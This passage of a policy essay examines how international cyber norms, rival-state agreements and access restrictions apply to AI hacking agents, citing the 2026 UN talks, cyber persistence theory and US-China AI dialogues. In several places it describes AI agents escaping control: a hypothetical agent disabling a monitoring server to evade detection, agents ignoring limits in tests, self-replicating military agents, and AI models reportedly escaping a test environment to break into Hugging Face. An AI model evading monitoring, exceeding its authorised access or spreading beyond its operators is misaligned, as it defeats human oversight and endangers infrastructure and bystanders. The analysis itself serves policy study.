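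The states largely agreed about the danger. Singapore said AI shortens the time between finding and exploiting a flaw, allows thousands of simultaneous attacks at low cost, and lets less skilled people take part. The Netherlands mentioned the rise of AI agents, Greece spoke of autonomous cyber tools, and Switzerland said attackers already use AI for "sophisticated or even autonomous" operations. France was more cautious, saying AI had made attacks faster but had not fundamentally changed them.

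Türkiye made the most detailed proposal. It asked the Mechanism to consider shared risk assessments, voluntary norms for developing and deploying highly capable models, responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities, structured sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents, and closer links with other talks on AI governance. Switzerland saw no need for new norms or confidence-building measures, because the existing ones are broad enough and not tied to any particular technology. Estonia said the Mechanism should deal with AI's effect on cyber threats but was not the place to negotiate rules for AI. France took a middle position, asking the Mechanism to examine in more depth how the voluntary norms apply.

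The United States did not address AI in its national statement on threats. It wanted states to carry out the eleven norms and warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist", which is hard to reconcile with Türkiye's second proposal. Russia was more concerned with companies and wanted to discuss technology developers, including AI firms, that present themselves as neutral while working for their countries' armed forces and intelligence services.

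Algeria and France both raised the issue of access to the models. Algeria warned that if a few actors hold the most advanced capabilities, the digital divide could become a "security divide". Governments without those capabilities may care more about getting defensive tools than about a new prohibition.

### Military AI and the Manchester Compact

Other diplomats are discussing AI in separate forums. The UN held its first informal exchanges on AI in the military domain in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as a possible route to a single permanent forum, but warns that great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

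*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, examines the cyber talks for lessons that future talks on military AI could use. It highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. These themes are closer to the cooperative norms than to the three prohibitions. The cooperative norms will probably also transfer more easily, because contact points, consultation after an incident and care with suppliers make as much sense for a drone or a targeting system as for a computer network.

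Other norms would need more work to apply to military AI. Norm (j) encourages people to report vulnerabilities, but an army will not readily tell outsiders about a flaw in its targeting model. Norm (k) protects emergency response teams, and military AI has no obvious equivalent. Norm (c), on the use of a state's territory, depends on activity passing through networks that the state can act against, but a military system may run entirely on its owner's equipment. A hacking agent presents fewer of these difficulties because its actions are already cyber operations.

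The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

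In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Burnham is acting as a norm entrepreneur, with the G20 as a platform. The compact would concern how people supervise AI more than whom states may hack, so it could support the cyber norms without replacing them. Disclosing incidents, for example, would give accusers evidence. But the compact is still a proposal, and the G20 also works by consensus.

### The critical infrastructure norm applied to an agent

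Suppose a military intelligence service tells an AI agent to gain and keep access to a neighbouring country's electricity company, but doesn't tell it to interrupt the supply. To avoid detection, the agent disables a monitoring server that the control room also relies on, and a city loses power for six hours. Most of norm (f), as written, applies to this case.

| Words of norm (f) | Applied to the agent | New reading needed? |
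|---|---|---|
| "A State should not conduct" | The service launched the agent, so the state conducted the operation | No |
| "or knowingly support" | A state may know that a contractor runs agents without knowing what they will do | Yes |
| "ICT activity" | The term covers an intrusion by software or by people | No |
| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | The same law applies, with the same disputes about it | No |
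| "intentionally damages" | Nobody ordered any damage | Yes |
| "otherwise impairs the use and operation" | The city lost its electricity | Perhaps not |
| "critical infrastructure" | The agent must recognise such systems before it acts | In part |

The word "intentionally" causes the most trouble. If it refers only to what the operators wanted, a government could give its agents vague goals and disown every bad result. The agent's own records might show that it chose to disable the server as a means to its goal, but relying on them would have states arguing about a program's purposes when the norm is addressed to governments. A more workable reading would treat a state as intending damage if it released an agent it knew was likely to cause damage. That stretches the word towards recklessness, and states would have to accept the change.

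The victim could also argue that "intentionally" grammatically modifies only "damages", not the clause about impairing infrastructure, so the norm already covers an accidental blackout. The accused state would answer that "otherwise" extends the requirement of intent to the second clause.

The word "knowingly" needs a similar adjustment. A government that has seen a contractor's agents ignore their limits in tests should not be able to plead ignorance when they do so abroad. Few states would publish a complete list of their "critical infrastructure" for foreign agents to avoid, because it would also serve as a list of targets. States could instead agree that operators must instruct their agents to stop when they encounter control systems or hospital equipment. The category may also grow, since Mexico told the plenary that critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI.

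States already paraphrase the norm freely. The American delegate told the plenary that states should not conduct or knowingly support malicious activity "targeting critical infrastructure". This version omits the agreed text's reference to international law and the word "intentionally". It could cover dormant code in a power grid, which the agreed text arguably does not. But an agent that disrupts a grid by accident has not obviously targeted it, so states could still dispute whether the American wording covers this blackout.

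### Whether one state can block progress

Under the consensus rule, a state that benefits from hacking can block any attempt to tighten the norms. According to WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026), the 2025 report added little because states did not want to go further. In July China objected even to choosing discussion topics by how much support they had, because this would turn consensus into a kind of vote. Türkiye's proposal could therefore be delayed for years.

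Supporters reply that states can keep using the existing text even when a veto blocks a new one. France did not need anyone's approval to accuse the FSB, and on Switzerland's view states do not need approval to apply the norms to AI. Unanimity also helps, because no government can say that others imposed the norms on it. Smaller groups can draft rules first, as France and Britain are doing in the Pall Mall process on commercial hacking tools. That process produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, and negotiations on guidelines for companies began in July 2026.

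This is a good answer where the words are clear, but a weaker one for "knowingly" and "intentionally". One group's reading of those words does not bind the others, and the states that use the most agents will have the most to gain from a narrow reading. Brazil warned in July that discussions confined to like-minded groups lose reach and legitimacy.

### Whether AI moves too fast

The AI Security Institute gives two estimates of how fast the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is doubling. That length would double about ten times at the faster rate, or six at the slower, between the July plenary and the middle of 2030, the year of the review conference. EU Cyber Direct adds that the forum is now permanent, so states no longer face an expiring mandate that forces them to compromise, and that norms written for conduct directed by people are harder to apply to AI that acts autonomously.

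Supporters can answer that a norm about which targets are off limits does not go out of date with each new AI model. Norms also seem to form faster than they once did. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that norms on violence against women took less than twenty years to go from emerging to spreading rapidly among states, compared with eighty for women's suffrage. They also noted that wars and other major shocks can speed up the search for new rules. A serious attack by an AI agent might do the same, although it would be unwise to rely on one.

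The last stage, internalisation, may change more than the others. People internalise a norm over years, through training, professional habits and the fear of disgrace. An agent's operators can put a prohibition in its instructions, and its developers can train it to refuse certain targets, in far less time. They can also remove these limits just as quickly. The agent will not resist out of professional habit unless someone has built that resistance in, so the norm would depend even more on what governments and developers want.

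## The view that states will not give up a useful secret capability

Sceptics doubt that governments will want such limits on their agents. A hacking capability is useful almost every day and easy to keep secret, and a government that gives it up cannot be sure that its rivals have done the same. On this view, the cyber norms would have failed even with more time and better drafting. AI agents make hacking cheaper and let governments do more of it, so governments will be even less willing to give it up.

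### Persistent engagement

Three Americans have developed this view most fully: Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, Emily Goldman of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati. Their theory underpins persistent engagement, the doctrine that Cyber Command published in 2018. Their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) sets out the theory in full.

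The theory starts from the fact that networks are connected, so any state's hackers can reach any other state's computers at any time. Its term for this is constant contact. Software also keeps changing, so neither an attacker's access nor a defender's protection lasts. A state that waits therefore loses ground to one that keeps looking for openings. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, an essay based on the book, contrasts this with nuclear strategy, in which states are secure when nobody acts and everyone expects retaliation.

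The gains from individual hacks are small but add up. North Korea has stolen money online to pay for missiles that sanctions were meant to stop, and China has shortened its weapons research by copying American designs. No single theft was worth a war, so threats of military retaliation against this kind of activity are not credible, and the theory reserves deterrence for hacks comparable to an armed attack. Below that level, a state has to find its own weaknesses before others do and exploit those of its attackers. It succeeds if hostile operations achieve nothing of strategic importance, whether or not the attackers decide to stop.

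On this view, promises do little to restrain states. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argued that like-minded governments can easily agree on norms, but that the states whose conduct matters most do not regard those norms as legitimate. They proposed tacit bargaining instead, an idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which rivals who distrust each other can learn each other's limits by watching what the other side does and avoids. In *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms*, Fischerkeller (2022) added that states could enforce a rule through repeated disruption. For example, a state that wants to prohibit botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, should keep taking them down.

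Fischerkeller and his colleagues therefore doubt negotiated promises more than norms, which they expect to emerge from practice. Even that expectation may be too hopeful. Perkovich (2022), in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, found their diagnosis persuasive but saw no reason why Russia, North Korea or Iran would change their behaviour, since they gain a great deal from hacking and lose little. Some of Fischerkeller's own examples support his doubt. The operators of the Trickbot botnet had rebuilt their control system two months after Cyber Command disrupted it. Another botnet, Dridex, was running again in under 48 hours, though at far lower capacity.

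AI agents may make tacit bargaining even harder. Schelling's method requires each side to act in a recognisable pattern, so that its rival can see which limits it is keeping to. If an agent chooses its own route through a network, the rival cannot easily tell whether the state intended a move as a signal or the agent improvised it.

### Dubber and Lazar's case against a ban

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, apply similar reasoning to AI. By a military AI cyber agent they mean a fully autonomous agent that plans and executes cyber operations for a state. Their main concern is that a state could lose control of such an agent. They consider whether an international ban would prevent this, and conclude that it would not. Their reasons, together with what they say about states' motives, form this argument:

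| Premise | Reason | Special to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| States want the capability | Threatening electricity, fuel and water gives a state leverage, even over a stronger rival | No |
| Automatic retaliation is an additional attraction | An agent could strike back after an attack had killed or cut off its government, as a "cyber dead hand" | Largely |
| States will deploy agents early | Each fears falling behind, so they will accept incomplete testing | No, but untested agents are less predictable |
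| Attacks are cheap and deniable | Small states can afford them and deny responsibility | No, though AI lowers the cost further |
| Verification is difficult | Disclosing an exploit destroys its value | No |
| Code spreads | People can copy stolen software, unlike nuclear material | In part: stolen model weights could be enough to rebuild an agent |
| A ban would miss the most dangerous actors | Secret work would continue, and criminals and rogue states would ignore the ban | No |

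Most of these premises apply to any cyber tool, so the argument depends mainly on the record of efforts to restrain state hacking. Someone who thinks those efforts have worked better than is usually believed will be less convinced. Some premises are weaker for agents than for older tools. The point about verification, for example, concerns exploits, which become useless once the software's maker sees the flaw and fixes it. A model that can find new flaws remains useful after an inspector has seen it, although its owner would have other reasons to refuse inspection.

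The paper's most distinctive claim about AI is that replication is the decisive difference between a cyber agent that escapes control and a physical autonomous weapon that does so. A drone eventually runs out of fuel, but an agent could spread copies of itself, or pieces of its model, across computers in many countries, and defenders would have to find every one. Ordinary computer worms also copy themselves, but AI adds the ability to plan and adapt while spreading. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow and unreliable connections would hamper an agent distributed this way, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

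An agent that can replicate would be dangerous if it escaped, but that doesn't explain why a ban would fail. The danger could even help the case for restraint, because a government that might lose control of its own weapon has a selfish reason not to build it. Dubber and Lazar's premise about early deployment explains why a government might build it anyway, since it may fear its rival's agent more than its own.

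In 2025, they thought the main missing component was a module that could reliably direct a whole operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, the British test network with no planted route, suggests that much of that module now exists.

They reject a ban because they expect it to fail and to make defenders complacent. But they still want governments to keep these agents away from proxy groups, and researchers to weigh the risks before publishing models with strong hacking skills.

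### How governments now speak and act

Recent American policy fits the sceptics' expectations. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promises to use the full range of offensive and defensive operations and to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". It also promises to adopt agentic AI quickly "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this second promise as a move towards using autonomous agents for attack as well as defence. The promise does not specify how much an agent may do without approval. The strategy also promises diplomacy to make agentic AI serve "global stability", but proposes no limit on its use.

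Staff shortages are another reason to expect states to use hacking agents. The Council on Foreign Relations says Cyber Command has struggled to produce enough forces for its existing missions, and doubts that the command can support a war and expand disruption campaigns at the same time. Agents could let the command run more operations with the same staff.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that allow it to use their AI on classified systems, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. In June, news reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

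*Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026, went further by allowing vetted American firms to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. Officials must approve each operation in writing, and the government may require a firm to post a bond of at least $1 million. The two officials who run the programme may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force.

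The memorandum does not mention AI, but Just Security notes that nothing in it excludes AI agents and thinks the administration is likely to be open to them. The memorandum excludes a group as a target only if the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under that government's direction, and officials must assume that neither is true unless they have clear intelligence otherwise. American firms could therefore end up attacking hackers who work part of the time for a foreign intelligence service. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a tougher stance but finds that the memorandum lacks details on which the programme's success depends.

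President Trump expressed the sceptics' view bluntly on 15 May 2026, while flying home from a summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. He told reporters that the two had discussed cyberattacks and spying, and said, "We spy like hell on them too," according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). When a reporter asked about Chinese intrusions into American power and water systems, which officials believe China could use for sabotage if it invaded Taiwan, Trump replied, "Well, you don't know that," though he thought it very possible.

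CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* read the remarks as conceding that the two countries behave alike. It also noted that in December 2025 the administration had paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into American telephone networks, because officials feared the sanctions would endanger a trade deal. Speaking openly about espionage breaks no UN norm, so the answer about power and water systems is better evidence for the sceptics. Norm (f) was written to protect such systems, and an American president passed up an easy opportunity to object.

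Other countries are moving in the same direction. Japan, long cautious about any offensive role, passed a law in May 2025 that allows its police and armed forces to enter and disable foreign servers used in attacks. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026), written for an alliance of technology companies, describes a growing number of governments moving from defensive to offensive strategies in response to attacks by other states. An expert quoted by AFCEA, an American military communications association, said, "Every [nation-]state now wants a cyber command." In August 2026 Taiwan reported a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack and said it suspected groups linked to China.

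### Defence without an agreement

Sceptics prefer measures that a country can take without its rivals' consent. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing infrastructure networks into segments, so that an intruder in a water plant's controls cannot move on to the electricity grid. They also want operators to keep manual controls and paper records for essential services. This advice is not new, and they acknowledge that operators often neglect it because of cost and complexity. These measures would work against both human hackers and AI agents, whichever government sent them.

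Faster patching matters for a similar reason. The agents that British officials have observed exploit no new kinds of weakness, so installing published fixes promptly would deprive them of many easy targets. But a state cannot fully follow this advice while also pursuing the offensive half of the sceptics' programme because, as Bogaciov points out, a flaw that a government keeps secret for its own operations stays open in everyone's software.

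Defenders can also use AI. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, argues that governments should authorise some defensive actions in advance, such as blocking connections and isolating machines, because an agent may need to take them almost instantly. Entering another country's systems would still require a separate government decision. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the European Union to invest in AI defences and real-time monitoring and to rely less on American models.

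Some evidence suggests that this can work. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected them almost at once with the help of its own agents, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The article predicts that AI will favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run. But a small water utility would be unlikely to respond as quickly as an AI company like Hugging Face.

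The remaining measure is to disrupt attackers on their own networks. The FBI has removed Russian-linked control software from thousands of hijacked devices and closed the openings that the hackers used. Such operations bring immediate relief even if the attackers later recover. But attackers often work through other people's computers, so a counterattack may damage an innocent organisation and lead to further retaliation. This risk grows with the number of participants.

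### Why states have held back from destructive attacks

Supporters of the norms can point out that states have done far less damage than they could have. If promises were worthless and every advantage tempting, they can argue, we would expect foreign governments to attack power stations and hospitals constantly, which has not happened.

Sceptics answer that restraint has mostly served the attackers' own interests. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, accept that cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack are rare, but attribute this to deterrence by other means. A government that blacks out an American city has to expect a military response. Fischerkeller also says the norms prohibit things states were not doing in peacetime anyway. For example, norm (k) prohibits attacking another state's emergency response team,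 but he knew of no reported case of a state doing so.

This explanation fits the general pattern that states hold back where retaliation could be severe, and steal data and plant dormant code where retaliation is unlikely. But following the norms would produce much the same pattern, because they prohibit damage and do not mention espionage. The pattern alone therefore cannot show which explanation is right, and whether conduct changed after 2015 is a separate question.

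Difficulty may also have contributed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that large attacks have rarely had strategic effects because attackers could not confidently predict the results or assemble enough experts. AI agents could make both easier.

If states have held back because they fear retaliation, AI agents need not change much, as long as victims can still identify the attacker. But if states have held back because destructive attacks are difficult, agents could make those attacks more common without any government becoming more aggressive. According to an analysis in Lawfare, stability may also weaken as international crises multiply, and the experience of the first three decades may be a poor guide to the next.

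Even if self-interest explains all of the restraint so far, states could still reach agreements. Schelling thought that enemies share an interest in avoiding accidental war even when they don't trust each other. Deterrence also works better when each side knows which actions will bring retaliation, and Fischerkeller and Harknett criticise American governments for deliberately leaving this vague. A state that wants its rivals to stay out of its power grid therefore has a selfish reason to tell them so clearly, and perhaps to accept the same limit itself.

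## The view that rivals can agree on narrow limits

Governments that spy on each other may still agree to do it less recklessly. People who hold this view accept the sceptics' main claim, that hacking will continue, and look for limits on how states do it. They would tolerate a break-in at a foreign ministry, for instance, but not the use of tools that spread to hospitals or leave systems open to criminals.

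Laura Brent of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls such limits technical norms, to distinguish them from political norms about how responsible states behave. Brent argues that political norms have little effect when they conflict with a state's core interests. Israel's leaders, for example, see Iran as a threat to their country's existence, so no rule about cyberspace will fully restrain them. Technical norms do not interfere with such interests. Brent compares them with two treaties that accepted the existence of nuclear weapons. New START limited how many the United States and Russia could deploy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits their spread to other countries. Brent acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because cyber limits would have no equivalent of traditional arms-control inspections.

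### The six norms of responsible offence

Two large espionage operations, both public by early 2021, show the kinds of conduct such norms are meant to distinguish. In one, Russian hackers hid code in updates from SolarWinds, an American software maker, but used the access against only 1% of the customers who installed it. They sent the rest a kill switch that closed the hackers' way in. In the other, Chinese hackers broke into every Microsoft Exchange email server they could, leaving openings that criminals with no connection to the operation soon exploited. Brent quotes the analysts Dmitri Alperovitch and Ian Ward, who called the Russian operation "even quite responsible" and the Chinese one "exceptionally reckless". The UN norms, which do not mention espionage, hardly distinguish between the two.

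Later in 2021, Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work proposed six norms in the article *Responsible Cyber Offense*. They wanted the United States to seek reciprocal agreements with China and Russia on the norms. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, has published doubts about each one.

| Norm | Technical measure | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Test tools before use | Trial runs on a cyber range | A range cannot reproduce the adversary's reaction |
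| Avoid indiscriminate targeting | Code that checks where it is before it acts | Even the best-equipped states have failed at this |
| Respect prohibited targets at every stage | Keeping out of medical devices, for example, even as a route to something else | There are too many kinds of device to list |
| Constrain automation | Limits on how far code can spread or act unattended | Malware on a disconnected network has to act alone |
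| Keep third parties out of backdoors (hidden ways in) | Locking or closing each one; guarding stored tools | Officials misjudge what others will discover |
| Design and oversee operations responsibly | Internal review and control of operators | Former operatives can sell their skills abroad |

Some of these doubts concern motive more than engineering. According to DGAP, Russia and Iran have tested their tools on neighbouring countries because they learn more from a real network than from a simulated one. Other doubts concern skill. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, but its destructive code acted only on equipment configured like the target's. Its developers therefore controlled the damage much better than the spread, and a useful rule would have to cover both damage and spread.

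DGAP's broader objection is that outsiders can almost never tell whether an operation was responsible, because a state that limits its targets may be showing restraint or may only want to avoid detection. This is true, but it matters less than DGAP suggests. The organisations that Russia's kill switch spared were better off whatever the motive, and a limit is easier to keep when it also helps the attacker stay hidden. DGAP also dislikes the word "responsible", which implies approval, and would prefer governments to declare some targets off limits and put defence first. Governments can do both and still ask intruders to close any access they opened.

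A more practical problem is that governments have not rewarded careful hacking. The United States publicly attributed both operations and disclosed technical details, but it also issued a new executive order against Russia, while its indictments of Chinese hackers concerned other campaigns. Brent thinks Russia therefore received the heavier penalty for the less dangerous method. Broader politics will always shape such decisions, but a government that wants rivals to follow technical norms has to punish careless operations more heavily than careful ones.

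### The six norms applied to an AI agent

Adams and colleagues had in mind malware that follows fixed instructions. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so an operator has to build the limits into both its instructions and the scaffold that runs its commands.

| Limit on the agent | How an operator could impose it | Could a victim observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | The scaffold blocks connections to any network not on an approved list | Partly: bystanders may find the agent on their machines |
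| Expiry date | The control server shuts down and implants delete themselves on a set day | Partly: investigators may find the date in captured code |
| No self-spreading | The agent cannot install working copies of itself on other people's machines | Yes: copies appear in unrelated networks |
| No open backdoors | The agent locks or removes every entry point it creates | Yes: investigators find the openings, as may criminals |
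| Testing before release | Repeated runs on a range, with defenders present | No |
| Human decision before a destructive effect | The scaffold holds the command until an officer approves it | No: the evidence is in the operator's own records |

A list of fixed targets is hard to write because the machines an agent will pass through are seldom known in advance. The list would have to name organisations instead, and the agent would still need to recognise a hospital scanner inside a permitted network. An expiry date is simpler. Stuxnet's was in June 2012, after which it stopped spreading. But a victim who sees no further activity from an agent cannot know whether it has expired or is hiding.

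The limit on self-spreading needs a precise definition, because every serious intrusion moves from machine to machine. An agent that logs in to a second computer with a stolen password, while its model runs on the operator's server, is still under control, because the intrusion stops if the operator disconnects the server. An agent is spreading itself if the second computer can go on to break into a third after the operator has disconnected. This limit addresses the danger that Dubber and Lazar consider decisive, and a state would give up much less than under the ban they reject, because it would keep its agent. Violating the limit would also leave evidence in many places, although someone would still have to establish whose agent it was.

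The requirement that a human approve destructive commands is the hardest limit to check. Even a very fast attack could have had human approval, because an officer can approve a command in seconds or well in advance. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people approved the important steps with very little work. The operator must also decide which commands count as destructive. Disabling a monitoring server might not require approval, even if it blacks out a city. An agent on a disconnected network cannot ask for approval, so the operator would have to authorise a specific effect beforehand or give up the operation.

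Testing has a similar weakness, because an agent can take different steps each time. A hundred safe runs on a test range show only that dangerous runs are uncommon, and the victim has to trust the attacker's report of those results.

### The US-China talks, from Beijing to Washington

The most important test of whether rivals can agree on narrow limits is whether the United States and China can. They have discussed military AI before. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television, their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

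When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) relays two press reports from early September about the subject of the talks, both based on anonymous sources. According to Nikkei Asia, the Americans' priority for Xi's coming visit was to curb AI-directed cyberattacks, while China wanted to reopen the question of export controls on advanced chips. Reuters described an American proposal that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information that would help stop such attacks before they spread. It also reported plans for a dedicated meeting in mid-September under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which a White House official denied.

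Bessent discussed AI during trade talks with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. The American fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange in the dialogue was to take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives a matching account from the Chinese side. Neither passage mentions cyberattacks, which were reportedly the first item on the American list.

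The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on this, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026). Trump meanwhile said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

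Accounts of the channel's progress differ. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents governments should report or what should happen after an alert.

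### Shenzhen and the statement on human involvement

China's foreign ministry would not give a date for the first dialogue meeting when a reporter asked on 8 October, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

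Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

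Bessent went further the next day, saying in a television interview that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither of Xinhua's reports on the meeting mentions an agreement on military decisions.

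| Point | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Official statement, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Official statement, September |
| Sharing of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Absent from the public summary |
| AI under human control | Bessent's speech, as a topic for discussion | Xi's remarks, as reported by Xinhua |
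| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Absent from Xinhua's reports |

Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both governments' written accounts. China may well accept the rest, since a pledge on military decisions would extend what the two countries said about nuclear weapons in 2024. But a government can easily disown a commitment that only the other side's treasury secretary has described. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

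Bessent's wording leaves a large gap. "Any military decisions" would cover an agent choosing its next step in a foreign network, whereas "major military actions" might cover only a blackout or something worse. Under the narrower wording, an agent could steal documents or plant dormant code with no human involved. Under either wording, the requirement for a human decision is the limit that a victim is least able to check.

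It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Neither Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Yonhap had said the promised "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' own meeting, in which case that meeting fulfilled the promise. ABC News described it as a separate dialogue devoted to AI, and there is no public sign that officials held one.

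Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, but it mentions no plans for AI.

### Fear of criminals and runaway agents

Espionage is a poor subject for a deal because each side gains by cheating and, as the sceptics point out, neither could be sure that the other had stopped. (Their 2015 agreement covered only commercial theft.)

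An agent that escapes its operators creates different incentives. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of one during a test and it begins to damage American hospitals. China would gain little by staying silent and would risk retaliation for an attack it never ordered. A prompt warning would protect both China and the hospitals, so the United States could believe that China had a reason to send one without inspecting anything. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate, made a similar argument on CCTV News. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

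Such accidents have already happened, and one American company took nearly three months to tell Australia that its agent had entered a government health system.

Criminals are another common enemy of the two governments. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against online fraud had produced good results and could go further. The American proposal for companies to share information about AI-directed attacks would similarly let the governments cooperate without either country's intelligence service having to disclose its own operations.

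The common interest has limits, though. Some governments tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. A state might also stay silent if the escaped agent were its own espionage tool, since a warning would expose the operation. States therefore have the most reason to warn about companies' agents and the least reason to warn about the secret military agents that worry Dubber and Lazar. Rivalry also affects how each side sees the problem. In the interview in which he praised the agreement, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

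### Whether a hotline restrains anyone

Supporters of the incident channel often compare it with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments had no fast, direct way to exchange messages. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line, and it opened that August. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, told CCTV News that the company had discussed a similar "red telephone" for AI.

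Critics can object that setting up a hotline doesn't ban any attacks. A government could warn its rival about one agent and launch another the same day, or use the hotline as cover by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. The UN's contact directory is a discouraging precedent, since Russia complained in July that none of its accusers had used it.

Supporters reply that a hotline mainly restrains the victim. A government that finds an unknown agent in its power grid must decide quickly whether it is under attack. A credible message that the agent has escaped, with instructions for stopping it, gives the government a reason not to retaliate. The danger of acting on a mistake is real. CCTV News cites a CNN report from September that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence just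 in time. A rival's warning could prompt the same kind of check. Other governments would soon stop believing such warnings from a state that kept describing its attacks as accidents.

This is a good reply for accidents, but it does not help against an attack that a government intends. The channel should not count as one of the limits that Adams and colleagues proposed, though it could lead to one. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident requires notice, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by exchanging technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A sensible first criterion would be that each government must report any self-spreading agent that escapes from its territory. Victims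 could often tell when a government had failed to report one, and a state that deliberately released such an agent would have to break a specific promise to do so.

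## The view that access to the tools should be restricted

Victims can check only a few of the limits that rivals might promise to place on their agents. Advocates of restricted access therefore want to control who gets the capability. Hackers work in secret and from anywhere, but only a few companies can train the strongest models. Those companies usually run the models on their own servers, where they can see what customers ask for and close accounts they catch attacking someone. In 2025 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Chinese espionage campaign without waiting for governments to agree on who was responsible. Such restrictions also don't need the consent of Russia or China, either of which can veto a new UN norm.

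### Commercial spyware as a precedent

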